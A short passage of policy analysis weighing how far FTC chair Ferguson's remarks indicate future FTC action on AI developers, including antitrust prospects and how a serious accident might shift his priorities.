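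Ferguson's remarks are only moderate evidence of what the FTC will do. He noted himself that Trump sets the administration's AI policy, and as a leader of the Super Intelligence Force he now works on industry-wide measures of the kind that can burden small companies. His opposition to an exemption doesn't mean he plans an antitrust case, since he has described competition between AI developers as healthy. A serious accident could also change his priorities, because pressure to prevent another might lead the FTC to accept some loss of competition.
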